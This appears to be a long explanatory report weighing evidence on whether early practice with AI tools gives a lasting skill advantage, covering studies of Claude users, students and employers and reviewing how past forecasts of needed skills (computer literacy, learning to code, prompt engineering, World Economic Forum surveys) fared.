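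The sample also leaves out everyone who tried Claude and gave up. Suppose 100 people sign up on the same day. Half of them succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, so the average is 60%. If half of the less successful people then quit, the average among those who stay rises to about 63%, though nobody has improved. This 3-point rise is about as large as the gap the researchers found within the same kind of task.

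Early adopters probably also differ from later ones in ways that the adjustments miss. The tasks with the most experienced users included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups, while newer users asked for haikus and sports scores. Comparing people within the same task accounts for these differences, but a professional editor may still explain what she wants done to a manuscript better than a student would, even on her first day with Claude.

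The age of an account is also a poor measure of experience with AI. Someone who opened a Claude account in January 2026 may have used ChatGPT since 2022. If many newer users had already used other chatbots, the comparison mostly measures familiarity with Claude, and the benefit of practice with chatbots in general could be larger than 4 points.

Even if practice explains the whole gap, the gap may not last. The researchers grouped users who had seven months' experience with those who had two years'. Newcomers may reach the same level after about six months. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that success keeps rising in users' second and third years.

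Anthropic did not repeat the comparison in its next report, in June 2026. It used time on Claude only as a rough sign of enthusiasm, to check whether enthusiasm explained why people who delegated more were also more optimistic about their careers. In mid-November, Anthropic's page for this research still listed 26 June as its last update.

One study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), followed the same people over time and found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than the comparison of Claude users, because fixed differences between people, such as talent, cannot explain a change in one person's output. But the tools improved over the same period, so the employees may have produced more without becoming any better at using AI. They also work for a company that makes the tools. And the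 gains came with adopting new tools, which late starters can do too.

### Students who started earlier

Two studies found little connection between when students started using AI and what they later did with it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, in spring 2025. The researchers allowed about half of the students to use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic, and about 70% of that half did.

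Students who had started using AI for their studies before autumn 2024 were 12 percentage points more likely than the others to use the ChatGPT account they were given. Chance could easily explain this difference, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, including how often students used AI. Frequent users were 36 points more likely to use the account, and still 28 points more likely after the same adjustment. How often students used AI therefore predicted their use of the account better than when they had started.

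This is weak evidence against a head start. The comparison included only 107 students, and after adjustment the data are consistent with early adopters being from about 27 percentage points less likely to use the account to 17 points more likely. The researchers also measured whether students chose to use AI, which is a poor measure of how well they used it.

Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, asked more directly about skill. In summer 2026 they surveyed 313 university students in China, of whom about a quarter had used AI for their studies for less than six months and another quarter for more than two years. The students chose the description that best fitted how their skill had developed:

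| Pattern of improvement | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Fast at first, then a plateau | 34.2% |
| Steady | 28.4% |
| Slow at first, then faster | 21.1% |
| Up and down | 12.8% |
| Little or none | 2.9% |

If practice with AI compounds, users should improve faster over time, but only about a fifth of the students described anything like that. The most common answer was that improvement leveled off, which would let late starters catch up.

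Time since first use did not differ between students who chose different patterns. If a plateau took years to reach, the students who reported one should have started earlier than the rest. Perhaps people reach it within months, or perhaps students who had used AI for only a few months could not yet tell a plateau from a pause. Students who had started earlier reported slightly larger academic gains, but the correlation was 0.11 and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Reported gains correlated more strongly with how often students used AI (0.22) and with how they rated their own general digital skills (0.28).

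An earlier survey by the same two researchers points the other way. Fan and Liu (2026), in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students*, analysed answers from 915 students of the humanities and social sciences in January 2025. Nearly all thought AI had made their studying more efficient, however long they had used it. Reports of better academic performance rose gradually with experience. Reported gains in creativity, independent thinking and motivation were similar among students with one to two and two to three years' experience, but much higher among those with more than three.

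That jump is weak evidence for an early start because the dates don't make sense. ChatGPT had existed for only a little over two years in January 2025, so a student who reported more than three years' experience must have used older and much weaker tools, counted a different kind of software, or misremembered. The group may also be mostly technology enthusiasts, who would tend to give enthusiastic answers. Fan and Liu note that they compared different students rather than following the same ones, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone's gains grew with time.

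### Misjudging the benefit

Both of Fan and Liu's surveys rely on students to judge their own progress, and people can be badly wrong about what AI does for them. In 2025 the evaluation group METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. According to Contractor and Reyes, the developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been about 20% faster, but the tools had actually slowed them down by 19%.

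AI coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how much they help developers now. The developers' mistake still matters for the argument about learning by doing, because people improve through practice when they can see what works. If experienced developers don't notice that a task took longer with AI, they could keep up a bad habit for years, and starting early would give them more time to settle into it.

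Contractor and Reyes found a similar mistake among students who had not been allowed to use AI. These students thought it would have raised their test scores by 25.5 percentage points, when the real gain was 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 on average. Trying the tool may have made them more realistic, but many guessed that it had made no difference.

In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude. Of these people, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode even while people report learning more. The survey also left out occasional users, and about 30% of participants worked in computing or mathematics.

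### Novices and experts

Studies that measured work directly suggest that AI helps beginners in an occupation most, at least on some tasks. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, cite a study of customer support agents by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. An AI assistant made the agents 15% more productive on average, with gains of up to 36% for the least skilled and almost none for the most experienced. The AI narrowed a lead that the experienced agents had built over years, but that lead came from experience in the job, not from experience with AI.

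The same paper cites an experiment in which management consultants did a task beyond the AI's ability. Those who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The AI was from 2023, and current models can do far more. But every model has limits, and users who can't tell where those limits are will trust some wrong answers.

Practice might teach people where that limit lies, as advocates of an early start expect, but recognizing it could also depend on knowing the subject. One of the 18 students Fan and Liu interviewed had accepted a wrong answer about tax law, a field the student did not know, and concluded that judging what AI produces requires understanding the field. Another student checked answers against a second AI tool, which fails if both make the same mistake. In the survey, 89% of students said they had become more efficient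 with AI, but only 74% said they had become better at judging whether its answers were accurate.

Cho and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that companies benefit most from AI when everyone takes about the same time to learn to use it and then levels off at a good standard. Employers and early users may therefore want different things. An employer gains if every new employee can use the tools well after a week, but someone who has used them for three years would then have almost no advantage.

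### Whether prompting techniques last

Many early users collected prompt engineering techniques, such as telling the chatbot to act as a senior architect or filling in a template someone else had written. Some people expected prompt engineering to become a profession.

*Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that ran from April to August 2025 and asked 109 software engineers, most of them in Germany, to rate ten prompting techniques from 1 to 5.

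| Technique | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Giving background information | 4.0 |
| Giving very specific instructions | 3.9 |
| Showing examples of the result wanted | 3.6 |
| Refining the prompt by trial and error | 3.5 |
| Building a custom chat for a particular task | 3.3 |
| Giving the chatbot a role | 2.9 |
| Using ready-made templates | 2.8 |

The engineers gave the highest ratings to things that would also help a human colleague, such as background information and clear instructions. A manager who has spent ten years briefing staff may therefore already have much of the skill. Tricks specific to chatbots got the lowest ratings, which fits Friedrichsen's claim that such tricks soon go out of date.

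These ratings are opinions, and the engineers may have misjudged the techniques just as METR's developers misjudged the tools. They also rated each technique only once, so the survey can't show whether any had become less useful. A proper test would give an old model and a new one a few hundred tasks with known answers, with and without each technique, and compare the scores. Suppose that telling the chatbot to act as an expert raised the old model's score from 60% to 66% but left the new one's at 85%. People who had learned that technique early would no longer have an advantage from it. If background information helped the new model as much as the old one, the habit of supplying it would still be useful.

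Fan and Liu's interviews give a similar impression of what improves with use. Several students said they had moved from general requests to specific ones. One had started by asking for summaries of papers and now asked about particular research problems. But two students said better AI models had been important to their improvement, and newcomers can use those models from the start.

### What employers pay for

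Hale reported that in surveys, most employers say they would pay more for AI skills. But employers don't have to act on their answers, and the companies that run such surveys often sell training. Researchers can get a more reliable answer by sending employers pairs of invented job applications that are identical except that one lists AI skills, then counting the invitations to interview. This avoids selection bias because the researchers decide which applicants have the skills.

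To test the value of an early start, researchers would have to make the two applications differ in how long the applicant had used AI. If employers invited someone with one year of experience as often as someone with four, the three extra years would have no value in getting an interview. Even a clear preference for four years would show only what employers believe, because they would not have seen the applicants work. The result would also cover hiring in only one year, so it couldn't show whether the preference would last.

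The time newcomers need to catch up also limits how much extra employers should pay for experience. Suppose an employee who has never used a chatbot produces 20% less than an experienced user for three months and then catches up. The employer loses 5% of a year's work, so an applicant who already has the skill is worth a one-time premium of about that much. If catching up took two years, the same gap would be worth 40% of a year's work, and employers would have good reason to compete for experienced users.

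Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers there had begun to put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and relatively less on technical expertise and carrying out the work. Anthropic is an unusual company, and its managers may take skill with AI for granted in applicants. But if other employers move the same way, general skills will matter more in hiring than years of experience with chatbots.

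Anthropic was also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. People usually develop judgement in junior jobs, so young people may find it harder to gain the skill that employers now want most. Using AI early would help them only if it could replace some of that experience.

So far, there is little sign that AI users in general earn more. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no sign of higher pay, but it covered ordinary workers, so it does not rule out higher pay for a small number of specialists.

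### When AI lowers what people learn

An early start may have a downside if people learn less because AI does the work for them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this by letting Turkish high school pupils use GPT-4 to practise mathematics. Fan and Liu report that pupils who had something close to the ordinary chatbot did better during practice than pupils without AI, but worse in a later exam taken without it. Other pupils had a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions. This reduced the harm, but they did not do significantly better in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI.

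In a study for Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar drawback among programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Contractor and Reyes, those who used AI while learning scored substantially worse on a later test taken without it. Programmers who asked the AI to explain the code it had written did better than those who left the work to it or kept asking it to fix errors.

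In Contractor and Reyes' own trial, students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. All of them then took a test without AI, and the students who had been allowed to use AI earlier scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. Part of that gain probably came from cheating, because more students in the AI group broke the rules and looked things up during the test. The researchers estimate that cheating explains about a fifth of the gain. A week later the students took a surprise test, and no one was found breaking the rules. The AI group still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, although this result was only marginally significant.

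Their students could not use the time they saved for anything else. Students in both groups worked for about 33 minutes, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes can go out. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the fall in AI users' exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Exam scores were just as high among pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as others.

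The students in the trial who asked AI to write for them may have learned less. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found seven students who had used ChatGPT only to do the work for them. Their essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but slightly worse a week later, when they had to write without ChatGPT. The 46 students who had used ChatGPT only for help, mostly to explain ideas, were still ahead on the test after a week. Seven students are too few to prove anything, and those who let AI write their essays may have been less interested in the subject to begin with.

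Six other experiments, including the Turkish trial, avoid that problem by randomly assigning how learners are steered to use the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered towards using AI as a tutor scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In one of the other two, learners gained no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice on how to use AI led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Good habits in using AI seem to help, but written advice alone may not be enough to teach them.

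Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI. That is nearly twice the median effect Kraft found for school programmes. But many of the 14 experiments tested tutors that researchers had designed for learning, and a pupil who opens an ordinary chatbot at home may use it differently. The tests also came soon after the lessons, so the average can't show what pupils remember years later.

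Whether people learn from AI may depend on what they already know. The economist David Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI assistant for drafting. After using it, senior lawyers did better work on their own, but junior lawyers did not. This fits Love's worry about beginners, though an experiment with one profession isn't conclusive. The result also counts against giving children chatbots as early as possible, since children know less than junior lawyers.

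A pupil who starts using a chatbot at eleven and asks it for explanations may therefore learn more mathematics than classmates who start at fifteen, while one who hands in what it writes may learn less. Researchers who compared early and late starters without recording how they used AI would average these two kinds of pupil together and might find no difference.

### A study that could settle it

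Researchers could test whether early practice with AI gives adults a lasting advantage without waiting for today's children to grow up. They would recruit several thousand adults who rarely use AI and randomly assign them to three groups. An early group would get an AI subscription and paid tasks that gave them a reason to use it every week. A late group would get the same two years later. A taught group would wait two years and then take a one-day course based on what the early group had learned.

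On the day the late and taught groups began, everyone would do the same tasks with a new AI model that none of them had used. The tasks should come from several kinds of work and include some that the model gets wrong. Judges would mark the results without knowing which group each person was in. The researchers would repeat the test after six months, two years and five years, each time with the newest model, and would also test what people could do without AI.

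Some people would drop out, and the researchers would have to keep testing them, because testing only those who stayed would make practice look better than it is. Many people in the late group would also start using AI before their turn. The researchers could not prevent this, but they could record how much each person used AI and still compare everyone by the group the lottery assigned them to. If the late group used AI half as much as the early group during the first two years, the difference in use between the groups would be half as large as planned, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect of practice.

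The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10 standard deviations, it would need about 1,600 people in each group, and for a gap of 0.05 it would need about 6,300. The Butte College trial had 286 people in total. An AI company could easily recruit enough people, since it could offer the subscriptions itself, but independent researchers should run the tests and keep the data. With the participants' permission, the researchers could also match the results to tax or payroll records, as Fairlie and Bahr did, to see whether any advantage in skill led to higher pay.

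A lead that held or grew over five years would support the compounding argument, and one that vanished within months would support Eden's. Results from the taught group could also show that early users had learned useful things that other people could pick up in a day.

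## How past forecasts of needed skills fared

When a school decides what to teach an eleven-year-old, it is guessing which skills employers will want when she is twenty-two. People have made such guesses about computers since around 1980, and some are now old enough to check. But nobody has scored a fair sample of them. People tend to remember the spectacular failures, and companies that reprint old forecasts tend to pick the ones that came true. The known examples are therefore more useful for learning how forecasters go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

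### Programming for everyone

*Computer Literacy Education* (Rosenberg, 1989) examined why American schools taught computer literacy. One of the three reasons Rosenberg encountered most often was that everyone needed computer skills for work. Few people said which skills, but schools mostly took them to mean programming. A national survey described in *Beyond Computer Literacy* (D'Ignazio, 1983) found that most secondary schools with computers used them to teach programming. By 1985, a million pupils were taking programming courses.

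Forty years later, very few jobs require programming. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, ranked American occupations by how important programming is to them. Programmers and software developers held about 1.7% of all jobs in 2022. Adding the next eight occupations on the list, which include physicists, database administrators and web developers, brings the total to 3.7%. Some people in other jobs also write code, but far too few to make it a skill for everyone.

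The forecasters were right that computers would spread. An article in Creative Computing (1984) predicted 30 million jobs linked to computers by 1990. If that means jobs in which people use a computer, the prediction was too low, since some 26 million American workers already used one in 1984 and the share kept rising quickly. But the forecasters wrongly assumed that people who used computers would have to program them.

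Some people disagreed at the time. In December 1982 the Stanford economist Henry Levin told a conference in Washington that the main demand over the next decade would be for janitors, cashiers, nurses' aides, secretaries and truck drivers (Ranbom, 1982, *Scholars Question Assumptions About Training for 'High Tech'*). Levin had studied workers in Silicon Valley and found that many had skills their employers didn't use. Two months later he and Russell Rumberger wrote that new technology was far more likely to lower the skills jobs required than to raise them.

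Levin's case rested partly on arithmetic that many forecasters overlook. An occupation with 3 million workers that grows by 10% adds 300,000 jobs, while one with 300,000 workers that grows by 50% adds 150,000, yet newspapers write about the faster-growing one. Levin was right that few workers would need a computer scientist's training.

He was wrong about skill in general. Bishop and Carter (1990), in *The Deskilling vs Upskilling Debate*, found that professional, technical and managerial jobs supplied 52% of American job growth between 1978 and 1989, though they made up only a quarter of all jobs in 1978. Factory operatives, labourers and service workers supplied 9%, and the number of secretaries and typists did not grow. After inflation, technicians' weekly earnings rose by 16% between 1983 and 1989, while those of factory operatives and labourers fell by 5%. If skilled jobs had grown only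 because there was a surplus of skilled workers, skilled pay should have fallen.

The forecast that best fits the decade came from an essay in Education Week (1983), which argued that new technology called for "the same old skills of comprehension and logic", and that pupils could learn these as well in a good history course as in a good science course. The astronomer Clifford Stoll made a similar case in 1995, in a book passage collected by Elon University, when he asked whether anyone had ever spoken of "automobile literacy". Both were right, but employers in almost any economy would want people who can understand what they read, so a forecast like this can hardly fail. It also doesn't tell a school whether to buy computers.

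### What official projections got wrong

Levin and Rumberger based their forecasts on those of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government agency that counts jobs. The Bureau is a useful benchmark because it has more data than almost any other forecaster and publishes exact numbers. In August 1981 it projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would supply 28% of job growth between 1978 and 1990, but their actual share was nearly twice that. It expected 34% of the growth to come from operatives, labourers and service workers, almost four times their actual share. In 1983 it raised its projection for professional, technical and managerial jobs, but only to about 31% of growth up to 1995.

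Bishop and Carter blame the method. The Bureau estimates how many people each industry will employ, then how those workers will divide among occupations. If 2% of bank employees are programmers and the analysts have no firm evidence that this will change, they assume it will still be 2% in ten years. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they amount to a forecast that technology will hardly change the mix of occupations in each industry.

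The Bureau did no better at forecasting the balance between graduates and the jobs for them. In the early 1970s it expected supply to roughly match demand, but supply exceeded demand, and by 1980 young graduates' pay advantage over people with only a high school diploma had fallen by about 7 percentage points. In the late 1970s it projected a large and growing surplus of graduates. Their pay advantage instead rose by 23 to 26 points over the next decade, so skipping college in 1979 because of the projection would have been an expensive mistake.

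Levin and Rumberger had defended the Bureau's forecasts as more accurate than simply extending past trends. Bishop and Carter tested this by extending trends from 1972 to 1980 to forecast 1989. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than the Bureau's, though they already knew the outcome when they chose their method.

Bishop and Carter's own forecast for 2000 is a fairer test. They expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to supply 71% of job growth, against the Bureau's 44%, and predicted a bidding war for skilled workers. The Economic Policy Institute (1991), a think tank close to the labour movement, rejected the popular idea of a coming skills shortage and called its key predictions wishful thinking. On the mix of jobs, Bishop and Carter came closer than the Bureau. Managers and professionals rose from about 26% of American workers in 1990 to about 30% in 2000, while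 the workforce grew by about 14%, so they accounted for roughly 60% of job growth.

Some official forecasts have also been right. *Future Jobs of the Past*, a blog post by the consultancy Chmura, reviews projections from about thirty years ago of fewer typists and word processors, no growth in factory work, and a fast decline in electronic assembly jobs because of robots. In each case the machines that would do the work were already on sale. It seems easier to forecast which existing tasks a known machine will take over than what people will do instead.

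### Learn to code

When the charity Code.org launched its campaign for programming lessons in 2013, it warned that the United States would have 1.4 million computing jobs to fill by 2020 but only 400,000 computer science students.

For most of the following decade this looked like good advice. According to Fortune (2026), computer science was one of the safest choices in higher education for more than ten years because technology companies wanted so many programmers. Students responded, and American colleges awarded about 97,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2020, up from about 40,000 in 2010. The forecast of a million unfilled jobs had been based on a nearly fixed number of students, although the campaign was meant to raise that number. It also included only computer science students, but many programmers had studied something else or taught themselves.

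Hiring of young developers then fell. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that employment among young American developers had fallen 20%, although software job listings had risen 15%. Senior and AI-related roles led the recovery in listings.

The same advice therefore worked out differently depending on a pupil's age. A pupil who was seventeen when the campaign began and took a four-year degree graduated in about 2018, during the boom. One who was twelve had learned to code at a younger age and had five more years to practise before looking for work, but graduated in about 2023, after hiring had slowed.

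Fewer students are now choosing computing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that in autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment barely changed, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* reports that computing enrolment at four-year universities had already fallen by 8.1% the year before, more than in any other field. Together, the two falls reduced computing enrolment at four-year colleges by roughly a fifth in two years, though the latest figures are preliminary.

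Some of them may be preparing for similar careers under a different subject name. By autumn 2025, the National Student Clearinghouse counted nearly 80,000 students in data science and data analytics, which the government added to its list of subjects only in 2020. Some of those students might once have taken computer science.

Anyone who drops computing in 2026 is also forecasting the job market of 2030. That forecast is based on recent headlines, just as the rush into computing was. If the number of graduates falls by a fifth and demand recovers even partly, those who stayed may do well.

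### How much of the fall AI caused

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. The paper ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. It found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

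Firms did this by hiring fewer beginners. Departures fell in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, and basic pay hardly changed. Most people who already had a job in an exposed occupation in late 2022 kept it. Their advantage came from being hired earlier, so someone who wrote a first program at eight but left college in 2024 did not have it.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. Their strongest evidence that it did is the pattern of losses across occupations. Using Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude, they separated occupations in which people mostly have AI do the task from those in which people mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group, by about 10% for each standard deviation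 of such use, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, and adjusting for exposure to them left the estimates unchanged. The results also held when they left out computer occupations, so the losses are not limited to coding.

There are good reasons for doubt as well:

- Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. Some 13 of those 30 points only undid the boom.
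- Allowing for how many people in each occupation have degrees cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths by half, from 18 points to 9. Either something unrelated to AI hurt graduates, such as lost learning in the pandemic, or AI replaces exactly the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The data fit both.
- The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll records but only about 2 in a large government survey, with a confidence interval that included zero.

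Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to their own records and still found the link, so the disagreement may come from the data.

Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve, looked at coders of all ages in a national survey. They estimated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept the same share of each industry's workforce as the industries grew or shrank. A slump in technology companies would lower this estimate too, so any further shortfall must come from something particular to coding. They found such a shortfall. Coder employment is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT appeared. The Decoder reports that the gap comes to about 500,000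 jobs over three years, most of which would be jobs that firms never created rather than jobs that people lost.

AI might still raise the number of coders eventually. If it doubles what a coder can do and halves the price of software, employment of coders will rise if customers buy more than twice as much software and fall if they buy less. Crane and Soto think an increase is more likely in the long run, once businesses have time to invent new products. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised programmers' productivity more than they changed output or employment. With AI agents, the delay moved to code review, where reviewers took longer and sent more changes back. That would help explain why firms still want senior developers, who do much of the reviewing.

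Economists looking at the whole labour market see less of an effect. A Federal Reserve research note (2026) found no significant effect of AI so far, which it called unsurprising at such an early stage. In September, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) described a report which concluded that AI was not the main cause of graduate unemployment.

AI probably caused part of the fall in hiring of young people, but nobody yet knows how much. The cause makes little difference when judging the advice of 2013, because people who followed it at twelve entered a bad job market either way. It matters a great deal to anyone choosing which skills to learn now. Hiring of beginners should recover if firms had merely hired too many people in the pandemic, but it may not if AI is doing beginners' work.

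### The prompt engineer

In early 2023 some companies advertised for prompt engineers, and Anthropic offered up to $335,000 a year. Robin Li, head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, predicted that half the world's jobs would involve prompt engineering within ten years and that people who couldn't write prompts would become obsolete.

Prompt engineering barely appeared as an occupation. An Vu and Jonas Oppenlaender analysed 20,662 LinkedIn job advertisements in a 2025 study and found 72 for prompt engineers. When Microsoft asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new AI roles their companies were considering, prompt engineer ranked second from last.

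Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in autumn 2022 that he didn't expect people still to be doing prompt engineering in five years. He was better placed than most to know, because his company was trying to make it unnecessary. Other forecasters assumed that tools that were difficult to use would stay difficult. Coding tools show how quickly that can change. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces them from programs that completed a line of code, through assistants that edited files while a programmer watched, to agents that read a whole project, change it and run the tests themselves. The last two steps took about two years. Since June 2024, no single model has remained programmers' usual choice for much more than six months.

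Li's forecast runs to 2033 and could still come true in a loose sense, since hundreds of millions of people may well type requests to AI at work by then, as they now use spreadsheets. But few employers will pay extra for that skill. Like the forecasters of the 1980s, Li mistook a skill that many people would use a little for an occupation that would need many specialists. The Federal Reserve note reports that demand for AI skills has risen steadily and, since 2015, has spread from computing jobs to a wider range of occupations. Employers wanted accountants and marketers who could use AI, and mostly did not create a separate job for writing prompts.

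### What employers expect to need

Every two or three years the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, surveys large employers for its *Future of Jobs* reports, probably the most quoted skill forecasts in the world. Each report gives the share of workers' core skills that employers expect to change over about five years, and lists the skills they think will matter most or grow fastest.

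| Edition | Skills expected to change | By | Head of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 35% | 2020 | Complex problem-solving, critical thinking, creativity |
| 2018 | 42% | 2022 | Analytical thinking, active learning, creativity |
| 2020 | 40% | 2025 | Analytical thinking, active learning, complex problem-solving |
| 2023 | 44% | 2027 | Creative thinking, analytical thinking, technological literacy |
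| 2025 | 39% | 2030 | AI and big data, networks and cybersecurity, technological literacy |

The share has stayed near 40% through a pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT. Skills may change at a steady rate, or managers may tend to answer "about two fifths" to this kind of question. The figure for 2020 is also unsettled. The 2020 edition gave 40% for workers who would stay in their roles, while the 2025 edition gave 57%.

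The Forum did not check in any edition whether its previous forecast had come true. It asked a new group of employers about the next five years. If the forecasts of 2016 and 2020 had both been right, only about 39% of the core skills of 2015 would have been unchanged by 2025 (65% of 60%). Job advertisements suggest a slower pace. By Deming and Noray's strict count, fewer than a third of those in 2019 listed any skill that was new since 2007. The Forum never defined how much a skill must alter to count as changed, so its forecasts can't be compared exactly with this count. But if two fifths of everyone's skills changed every five years, job advertisements would probably list new skills more often.

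The Forum's lists followed the technology more than they anticipated it. "Technology design and programming" was in the top ten in 2018 and 2020. By 2025 AI and big data led the list of fastest-growing skills and programming was not in the top ten, but employers had known about ChatGPT for two years by then. The Forum also changed its categories between editions, which makes it hard to follow any one skill. Broad entries such as analytical thinking have lasted best, but like the 1983 essay they are hard to prove wrong, because an employer is unlikely to say that it needs less thinking.

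A survey like this is still useful as a record of what managers believe, which can affect whom they hire. But a manager in a large company knows little about which tools will exist in five years and faces no consequences for a wrong forecast.

### The half-life of a skill

Business writers often claim that skills have a half-life of about five years, or two and a half in technical fields. Half-life is a term from physics for the time it takes half the atoms in a radioactive material to decay, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of a skill is left.

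The idea that skills go out of date is much older than AI. At the conference where Levin spoke in 1982, a company chairman, Franklin Lindsay, said that technical change would make even the best engineers' knowledge obsolete within 10 or 15 years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer literacy's high stakes*, from 1983, called personal skills "perishable commodities". Psychologists and engineers had been using the term "half-life" since the 1960s. In 1972 the psychologist Samuel Dubin defined it as the time after training when new developments in their field have left professionals about half as competent as they were at graduation.

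The early versions were based on some measurement. In 1969 Stephen Zelikoff drew "erosion curves" for engineering from the courses that engineering schools had dropped from their catalogues over several decades. The curves showed changes in what colleges taught, but a college can drop a course on steam engines long before engineers stop using what they learned in it. The modern five-year figure has even less support. Consultants who quote it often credit *A New Culture of Learning*, a 2011 book by Douglas Thomas and John Seely Brown. The book is an essay about how people learn rather than a study of how long job skills last. Later reports of the figure mostly cite earlier reports.

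Data on job advertisements allow a rough check. If demand for a typical skill halved every five years, it would fall to about 19% of its original level after twelve years. With a half-life of two and a half years, it would fall below 4%. Either fall would meet Deming and Noray's test for an obsolete skill, so almost every 2007 advertisement should have listed several skills that were obsolete by 2019. Even in computing, only about 16% listed any.

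A skill may keep its name while its content changes, which could be a defence of the five-year figure. Job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 could both ask for Java, although programmers used it differently. But counting such changes makes the five-year claim harder to test. It also weakens the practical advice that usually comes with the claim, because people who knew the old Java had much less to learn than people who knew none.

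### Claims that nobody can score

Andrew Molnar helped popularize "computer literacy" with a 1978 paper that called it the next great crisis in American education. He later told eLearningInside that nobody had known exactly what the term meant. He and his colleagues liked it because it was broad enough to cover all the introductory courses then offered. That was useful for raising money, but a forecast that everyone will need computer literacy can't fail if its supporters can redefine the term whenever the technology changes, as they could when typing replaced programming in schools.

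Rosenberg noticed that supporters always said the benefits would come later and gave a technical reason for the delay, such as too few machines. These promises led schools to spend heavily on computers. The number in American schools rose from 250,000 to a million between 1983 and 1985, but the average school still had only one for every 40 pupils, so supporters could keep blaming a shortage.

The World Economic Forum's 2016 report repeated a popular estimate that 65% of children then starting primary school would end up in types of job that did not yet exist. Nobody could say what counted as a new type of job. A social media manager might be one, or might be a publicist with different tools. Even with a definition, the estimate could not be checked until those children, now about sixteen, are well into their careers.

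A forecast with a date and a number can still be too vague to be useful. The Christian Science Monitor article predicted that by 1986 every American over the age of five would have access to "some form of computer". A family that lived near a library with one machine might count. The article also repeated an estimate that in 50 years, by 2033, eight out of ten workers would be making computers or providing information and services. Since "services" can include the work of hairdressers, nurses and bank clerks, that was already close to true when the newspaper printed it.

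## How to forecast which AI skills will matter

Schools, employers and parents have to guess which AI skills will be useful, but they can make guesses specific enough to check later. "Pupils will need AI skills" is too vague to be proved wrong, as was the old forecast that everyone would need computer literacy. Making a forecast that can be proved wrong takes seven steps.

1. Name the skill narrowly, such as "setting up the AI agent our firm bought this year" instead of "using AI".
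2. Say who will benefit and by when.
3. Choose an outcome that someone can measure, such as pay or marks on a set of tasks.
4. Find similar skills from the past and see how they fared.
5. Adjust for what is new about AI.
6. Give a probability.
7. Write the forecast down and score it on the date you named.

It matters who benefits, because a forecast that learning software will help pupils could be right on average but wrong for those a school worries about most, such as the weakest third of the class. On the Ryan Institute on Complexity podcast, Reich said that when learning software has buttons for easier text or extra help, the high-performing pupils press them and the pupils who most need the help don't.

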